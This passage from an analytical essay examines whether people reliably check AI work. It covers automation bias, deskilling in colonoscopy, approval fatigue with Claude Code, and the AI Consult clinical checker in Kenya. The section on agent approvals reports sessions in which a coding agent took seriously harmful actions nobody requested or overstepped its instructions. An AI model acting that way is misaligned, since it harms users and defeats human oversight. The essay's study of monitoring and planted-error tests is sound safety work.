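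Review is also limited in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people who did not own the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public code of AI developers and other large organisations, people typically reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

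### Timing review outside software

Most studies of other kinds of work measure production and leave out review. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI on advertisements for a think tank. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker, with better text. An organisation that wanted to approve each ad before publishing it would have 50% more ads to check, and the productivity figure does not include that work.

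In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts took about 404 minutes to do a task and about 109 minutes, a little over a quarter as long, to compare two finished versions. If writing the instructions took no time, an expert could reject roughly seven drafts in ten and still break even on time. But someone had to write the complete instructions that came with GDPval's tasks. Ranking two versions is also different from making sure that one of them is safe to send to a client.

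Office workers' estimates are less encouraging. Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* reports a survey for Foxit, a company that sells document software, in which executives believed that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but said they spent about 4 hours and 20 minutes verifying its output, which leaves a saving of 16 minutes. Both figures are rough guesses, so the real saving could easily be zero or an hour, especially given how badly METR's developers judged their own time. The survey suggests that the executives notice how much time checking takes.

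People still need to check the AI's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Ways to make checking cheaper

In an article for managers, Microsoft attributes software's head start with AI to quick feedback, since developers soon see whether code compiles and passes its tests. The company advises other professions to define good work and make it measurable. It also argues that how much to delegate depends more on how clearly the work is defined than on how important it is. That goes too far, because even a perfectly defined drug dose needs a check before it reaches the patient. But a clear definition makes the check faster.

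An automated test runs new code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Once written, it can check every later draft in seconds. It covers only the cases its author thought of. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so a person should at least read the tests.

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide a stronger check. The author writes a proof in a formal language and a program verifies every step, so nobody has to read the thousands of lines that an AI may produce. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no help. Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a formal specification. Writing that specification can take longer than writing the code, so the method is mostly limited to software whose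 failure would have severe consequences.

For factual writing, the AI can link each claim to the passage that supports it. If a drafted letter gives a patient's potassium level, the reviewer can follow a link to the laboratory result instead of searching the file. The reviewer still has to open the link, since an AI can cite a real document that does not support the claim. Links don't help the reviewer find omissions, such as a symptom missing from the letter.

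Small units of work make it easier to reject only what is wrong. If each of ten changes has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a bundle of all ten has about a 60% chance of being entirely right. A reviewer who gets them separately can accept the good ones right away. The AI-written pull requests at He and colleagues' company were larger than the rest, with a median of 66 lines against 41. Units can also be too small. Ten paragraphs may each pass inspection and still contradict one another, so someone has to read the whole text at least once.

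Acceptance criteria are the conditions that a result must meet. It is best to write them before seeing a draft, because a reader can easily judge a fluent draft only by what it contains. For a clinic note, they might require every symptom the patient mentioned, when each one began, any change of medicine and the date of the next appointment. With that list and a recording of the visit, even a student on her first placement could find a missing symptom. If the list takes an hour to write and saves four minutes per note, it recovers that time after 15 notes, so it wouldn't be worth writing for a single note.

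### Polished prose and open-ended analysis

None of these methods helps much when a draft is mainly judgment. Suppose a publisher asks an AI why sales of its crime novels fell, and the AI blames a price rise and supplies a neat chart. To check this, an analyst has to find out whether the figures include e-books, whether a rival's bestseller came out in the same month, and whether another reasonable comparison would give a different answer. She would have worked through the same questions if she had done the analysis herself. The draft may also leave out choices the AI made, which she would have to reconstruct first.

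Errors can be harder to spot in an AI's report than in a colleague's because the AI's report may read equally well where it is wrong. A clumsy passage in a colleague's report often marks a point they hadn't thought through, and they can say which numbers they were unsure of. Bara notes that in seconds an AI can produce 20 pages that take hours to validate, and that validating them requires the same skilled people whose time the AI was supposed to save.

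A reviewer can check prose quickly when she already knows what it should contain. A doctor who has just examined a patient can compare the drafted note with her memory in a minute or two, while a colleague who wasn't there would have to listen to the recording. The best reviewer is therefore often the person who would otherwise have done the writing. An analyst can likewise do the analysis herself and let the AI write it up.

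### When the accelerator pays

The accelerator is a good choice when a competent reviewer can judge a draft in a small fraction of the time the work takes by hand, she can use most drafts after light correction, and the errors she is likely to miss are tolerable. A very quick check can make up for many bad drafts, as with the referral letters.

In an organisation, reviewers and everyone after them also need capacity for the extra work. If pull requests or drafted letters are already waiting for approval, faster drafting mostly makes the queue longer. According to Eastwood, Demirer advises moving resources to the late stages and using AI to ease the work there. Demirer and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

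A clinic or publisher can find out whether its work meets these conditions by timing a few dozen similar jobs and tossing a coin to decide which ones use AI. The measured time has to include writing the instructions, correcting the draft and any second review by a colleague. Asking staff whether they feel faster is not enough, because the developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI even though they were slower.

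## Do people go on catching the AI's mistakes?

An accelerator relies on a person to notice when a draft is wrong, and that person may get worse at noticing over time. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in factories and cockpits.

Bainbridge observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. The operator of an automated plant mostly watches, and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than running the plant on an ordinary day, and the operator no longer gets to practice by running it on ordinary days. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs a person least often, may need the most spending on training. She also mentioned a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors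 would never have.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That description fits work that takes as much expertise to check as to do, such as explaining why a publisher's sales fell. It is too strong for much of today's work, since a doctor can easily find a wrong date in a letter that is better written than her own.

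A reviewer may defer to the AI even when she could have spotted the error, lose track of what the AI is doing, or lose the ability to do the work herself. The evidence is strongest for deference.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag.

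*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both kinds of error among doctors. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens at work, because real products make far fewer errors and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

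In the smaller experiment, on omission, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers apparently took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect people from its mistakes. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also covers, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's help. Those whose model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

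Laziness may explain part of the effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. The study had 2,784 participants, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adds that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

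People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a trial of 50 doctors that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors who couldn't. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 may have dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test this.

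People defer to human experts too. In another experiment in the same review, doctors received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it misled them about equally in both cases. If a clinic replaced the AI's drafts with a senior colleague's, its reviewers might therefore be just as deferential, although the colleague would probably make different mistakes.

### Losing track of the work

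Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this. She also cited research on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to keep the plane on course. This masked the problem, so even trained pilots didn't know what state the aircraft was in. When they switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled and dived steeply.

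Experienced air-traffic controllers had a milder version of this problem in a 2005 simulation. A device warned them several minutes ahead when two aircraft were on conflicting paths. Near the end of the simulation, it failed to warn them of a conflict, and considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

Most of the evidence on awareness comes from cockpits and control rooms like these, but the same problem arises with AI agents. If an agent has been reorganising a company's files for an hour and then asks whether it may delete a folder, the user has to find out what the folder now contains, which she would already know if she had moved the files herself.

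### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

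The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The patients also differed somewhat, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

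A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
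|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest any loss may be temporary, because they tested doctors once the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on.

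The two studies are more consistent with doctors falling into a habit of searching less carefully than with a lasting loss of ability. But the studies are hard to compare closely. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it, and the Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps. Neither study followed doctors who had used AI since their first day of training, the group to which Bainbridge's worry about successors would most apply.

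### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents have turned checking into many small decisions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

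A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that anyone is careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who rejects 10 at random without reading any also approves 99%, but will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

To test whether people catch an AI's mistakes, Anthropic planted one in each session of a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through the session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An AI classifier that Anthropic built to review commands blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

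The testers also rejected a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop could be because people who click without reading get through more requests, so they make up more of the people who reach 50.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these results, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but their catch rate would have to be several times higher for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

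Experienced users let an AI agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

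That is plausible, but interruptions don't measure caught errors any better than approvals do. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who stop approving actions may also interrupt more because more goes wrong before they look.

### Which remedies work?

*Trusting the Tool* reports experimental evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes little time when the judgement is a single diagnosis, but writing a whole referral letter before reading the AI's version would defeat the purpose of having the AI write it. The doctor could instead commit to a diagnosis and a short list of criteria the letter must meet.

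Explanations from the AI are a less dependable way to help people catch its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Fluent reasoning may only give a reviewer another reason to agree, unlike a link to a laboratory result, which she can check.

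It should also help to make rejecting a draft as easy as accepting it. If doctors at a clinic can accept a draft note with one click but must write a reason to send it back, they will accept more notes when they're tired. *Bias in the Loop* recommends keeping the workload the same whichever answer a reviewer gives. Its experiment shows that effort matters, but it didn't test this fix.

Planted errors are the best way to measure a catch rate, as Anthropic's test shows. It is less clear whether they make reviewers more careful. Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers who know about planted errors might likewise start rejecting good drafts. But the sceptics in *Bias in the Loop* caught more errors, so a little distrust may be useful. Whoever plants the errors also needs to remove any that reviewers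 miss, especially from anything that will reach a patient.

*Rotating reviewers* has only indirect support. The half-hour limit on vigilance and the decline among Anthropic's testers both suggest that a fresh reviewer would do better, but neither result comes from a test of rotation. Rotation may relieve boredom, but a new reviewer knows less about the work in progress, so it probably suits a pile of unrelated letters better than one long project.

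Bainbridge proposed *periods of unaided work*, with operators controlling the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practising on a simulator where that was impractical. The Polish study suggests that simply having people work unaided some of the time may not preserve their skills. Its doctors worked without AI on many days, and in nearly half of all their colonoscopies after the AI arrived, but their unaided detection rate still fell. The rate might have fallen further without those days, and the doctors had no reason to treat them as practice. Unaided days do help with measurement, since the drop would have gone unnoticed if the AI had always been on. A simulator can also give people practice with failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for.

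The case for *fewer but more important checkpoints* is stronger, though most of the evidence comes from one company. Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to act, but 39% of the plans it presents before starting. This is surely due in part to plans containing more to disagree with. But a programmer who reads a plan can also notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, which is hard to see when approving the fortieth file command.

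When people check less often, something else has to check the actions in between. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so their projects may have differed. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

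### Choosing a role from a measured catch rate

A catch rate means little without the rate of false rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends measuring both. Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also sends back 20% of the good drafts. She stops 24 bad drafts and delays 194 good ones.

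The measurement also needs enough planted errors. In the earlier invented example comparing the roles, when each missed error caused a large loss, the accelerator was better than the verifier only if the reviewer caught more than about 52% of errors. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 46% to 72%, so either role could be better. If she catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, and the accelerator is probably better.

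If her rate is closer to the 13.6% rate for Anthropic's testers, the step is close to fully automated, even with her review. The clinic should then decide whether it would run the step without a reviewer. If so, it can drop the review and save her time. Otherwise, it can make the drafts easier to check, or have her do the work and let the AI check it.

A better AI can also lower the share of errors people catch, since a reviewer who rarely finds anything has less reason to look closely. Suppose the AI improves from 10 errors per 100 drafts to 1, while the reviewer goes from catching 60% of them to 20%. Fewer errors get through, 0.8 per 100 drafts instead of 4. But if each review takes six minutes, the reviewer spends 50 hours reading for every error she catches, up from 100 minutes. That could still be worthwhile for prescriptions, but it would be hard to justify for appointment reminders.

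## When should a person do the work and the AI check it?

If a reviewer misses most of the AI's errors, it may be better for her to do the work and have the AI check it. This doesn't save her the time that the work takes. But she has already thought the case through when she reads the AI's comments, so she gets the benefit of committing to a judgement first without extra work.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. A better reason for the doctor to go first is that if the AI misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without the AI's check, provided the doctor worked as carefully as she would have alone.

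Programs that check a person's work are older than language models. A 2003 report from the Canadian defence laboratory DRDC Valcartier describes "critiquing systems", which take a problem and a person's proposed solution and return a critique. It recommends them for work where nobody can program in all the relevant knowledge, or where people refuse to give up the decision. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested such a system on medical technologists identifying antibodies. Across four cases, those who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those without it.

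### Shared blind spots

An AI checker helps only where the person is wrong and the AI is right. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and an AI alerts her whenever it disagrees with her. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. One AI misdiagnoses 50 patients, all of them among her 100, so it catches her other 50 errors. A second AI misdiagnoses 100 patients, but only 10 of them are among hers, so it catches 90 of her errors. The second AI catches many more of her mistakes even though it makes twice as many as the first, but it also raises 90 false alerts, while the first raises none.

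A clinic should test an AI checker on mistakes its own staff have made, because a high score on medical exams doesn't show which mistakes the AI would catch.

An AI can also adopt errors from the person whose work it is checking. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models left it out more often too, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal. The models had been instructed to do their own analysis. Some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, barely changed their diagnoses.

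One remedy is to have the AI reach its own conclusion from the facts of the case before it sees the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues tested two others. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored much of the lost accuracy. Running the model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%.

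None of this helps if the facts are incomplete. If a doctor never asks about chest pain, an AI that reads her notes won't have that information.

### AI Consult and the timing of alerts

The best-studied AI checker of this kind is AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and works without a doctor in the room. Both versions of AI Consult described here used GPT-4o.

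Version 1, introduced in February 2024, required clinicians to click a button to get feedback. They did so in about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). In a later study, doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for feedback (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). In 62% of those visits, the clinician changed nothing afterwards.

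The reviewers judged some of the AI's advice harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 58% of those. Clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, they found that in many of them the AI had failed to object to a mistake already in the notes. A clinician can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change. This may explain the difference more simply than poor judgement does.

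Version 2, from January 2025, runs in the background and checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her original decision.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. A check that runs too early flags gaps the clinician is about to fill. Even with the final design, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

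Speed also mattered. When many clinicians used the system at once, responses slowed, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason at length before answering. That choice may have a drawback, since Lopez and colleagues found that in some model families, though not all, versions that reasoned more were less easily misled by a clinician's mistakes.

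### Better decisions without better outcomes

Korom and colleagues evaluated version 2 over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access, while the system ran silently for the rest. Independent doctors then rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

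These figures come from the main study period, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. During that first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could easily be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while in the comparison group it stayed at about 40%. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the management campaign. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

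*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial involving 103 clinical officers and more than 9,600 patients. The researchers looked for a larger effect on patients, which would have been more convincing than better notes. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

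Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial doesn't show one.

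Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as better, but there was no clear effect on patients. This may be because most of them would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up with little treatment. The 2025 results imply that raters found treatment errors in more than half of the comparison group's visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most of those errors evidently caused no failure within two weeks, though some, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, could do harm years later.

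The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop to 1.74%. Under the trial's statistical assumptions, detecting that drop would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000.

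Another possible explanation is that AI improves the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan, received comments from an AI, and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and rated both versions without being told which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

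Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the records. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined these patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training, so they may have been better judges. But the Kenyan ratings also came from written records, so they may overstate the improvement in care.

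The Nigerian health workers were poor at telling good advice from bad. Of the changes the AI recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the workers adopted, only slightly better than picking at random. Incomplete notes were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan further from the physician's.

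### When clinicians ignore an alert

Clinicians who are required to acknowledge an alert may still not act on it. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified.

The trial didn't link any of its 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult, but it was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. The 2025 study's 12 patient safety reports include three from the AI group in which following the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One concerned a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because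 the death happened in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear and Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

In three reports from the comparison group, the silent system had produced alerts that might have prevented the problem. One of those patients, a young adult with chest pain, also died. The crucial alert is easier to pick out after a death than during a busy shift, so we can't tell from these cases how many lives the alerts would save. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the AI's advice had created a new danger.

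A clinic could also block a prescription until the clinician changes it, but it makes sense to do this only for a few clear dangers, such as a recorded allergy to the drug, and to let a senior colleague override the block. The experts judged the advice behind 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and blocking every prescription that triggers a red alert would force clinicians to follow that advice too. For other red alerts, asking for a one-line reason would at least make the clinician consider the advice.

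### Too many alerts

Even a fairly accurate AI checker can raise mostly false alarms, because most of the work it checks is correct. In the earlier invented example, a person makes an error on 4% of steps and the AI catches 70% of those errors. Suppose the AI also wrongly flags 7.5% of the correct steps. Over 1,000 steps, it catches 28 of the 40 errors and flags 72 of the 960 correct steps. That makes 100 alerts, or one for every ten steps, and only 28 of them point to real errors.

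The share of alerts that are real falls as the person makes fewer errors. If she made errors on 1% of steps, the same AI would raise about 81 alerts, of which 7 would be real. An expert therefore has more reason than a beginner to ignore the same AI's alerts.

The alert threshold is how sure the AI has to be before it raises an alert. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The table compares three settings, again with invented figures.

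| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct steps flagged | Alerts per 1,000 steps | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 30 | 68% |
| Medium | 70% | 7.5% | 100 | 28% |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 228 | 16% |

Moving from the medium to the loose setting catches 8 more errors but adds 128 alerts. At three minutes per alert, each extra error caught takes 48 minutes, which is worthwhile if an error could kill someone, provided people keep responding to the alerts. If the person acts on fewer than 78% of the real alerts at the loose setting, she will fix fewer errors than if she acted on every real alert at the medium setting.

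During testing, Penda found that red alerts appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history. The requests seemed reasonable, but meeting them all would have required far longer notes than its clinicians normally write, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert. Because of another fault, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished section, which produced another red alert.

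Having separate levels for urgent and less urgent alerts avoids the need for a single threshold. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A system with only red alerts, and a threshold strict enough to keep their number tolerable, might not have flagged him. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time, which seems to be enough for her to keep reading it.

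### AI code review

Programmers face the same problem with AI tools that comment on proposed changes to code. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22,000 comments by 16 such tools on GitHub. Programmers were more likely to change their code when the comment was short, included a code snippet, and came from a tool that comments on specific blocks of code.

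The most popular tool did little of this. It wrote almost 90% of the comments, about nine for each set of changes it reviewed, and attached each one to the end of the changes in a file. The programmer then had to work out which lines each comment referred to. The tools relied on older models, and current models probably find more real bugs, but programmers still need time to work out what a vague comment means.

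Sun and colleagues also found that programmers acted more often on comments from reviews they had triggered themselves. The request itself may not make the comments more effective, because someone who requests a review has usually set aside time for it and may already suspect a problem. But clinicians at Penda often didn't ask for a check, and an automatic check also covers work that nobody thought to question, where a second opinion may be most useful. A team could run automatic checks for serious faults, such as security holes, and leave comments on style for when a programmer asks.

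Programmers may accept an AI reviewer's harmless suggestion just to clear it, so acting on a comment doesn't prove it was right. A team can measure what share of errors the reviewer catches by planting errors or by running it on old changes that later turned out to be faulty.

### Relaxing because a check follows

A verifier may also make people less careful, especially when it finds nothing. The breast-screening readers, for example, missed more cancers when the AI gave no prompt. At Penda, independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 21% of the visits where AI Consult's final signal on the diagnosis was a green tick, and treatment errors in 34% of those where its final signal on the treatment was green. Penda had added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A neutral message such as "check finished" would have solved this without suggesting that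 the work was right.

Penda's clinicians don't seem to have become less careful with the AI checking their work, at least over the study's 11 weeks. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. If clinicians had been leaving the AI to find their mistakes, one would expect that share to rise. Korom and colleagues take the drop as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the AI pointed them out. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, since their notes grew longer.

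Other workplaces can make the same comparison by running the verifier silently for some staff and counting the errors in everyone's first drafts. If the people who see the alerts start making more errors than those who don't, they are probably relying on the check. A silent period before launch also shows how many alerts to expect and how many of them flag real errors. But someone should receive the most serious alerts even during a silent test, because the verifier may detect a dangerous error while the patient is still in the clinic.

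## When should the AI offer options and a person choose?

The AI can offer a person several answers to choose from before she has reached her own, rather than checking her answer afterwards. A list is more useful than a single recommendation when several answers are defensible. For a patient with mild arthritis in one knee, for example, physiotherapy, painkillers and an injection may all be reasonable. If the AI suggests only the injection, the doctor may never discuss the others.

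A list also helps when the person knows or values something the AI can't take into account. For example, the patient may be afraid of needles. If the AI recommends only the injection, he has to reject it and the doctor has to ask the AI again. With a list of three treatments, they can rule out the injection and discuss the other two.

Options also help when the AI is unsure. If it puts the chance of eczema at 45% and of psoriasis at 35%, reporting only eczema hides how close the two probabilities are. When none of these reasons applies, a list mostly wastes time, as it would for a pharmacist looking up the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

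### Generating, narrowing, ranking and choosing

Whoever generates, narrows or ranks the options influences the result before anyone chooses. Suppose an AI finds 40 treatments, drops 36 that seem to suit the patient poorly, and ranks the remaining four. The doctor and patient make the final choice, but the AI has already made 36 of the 39 rejections.

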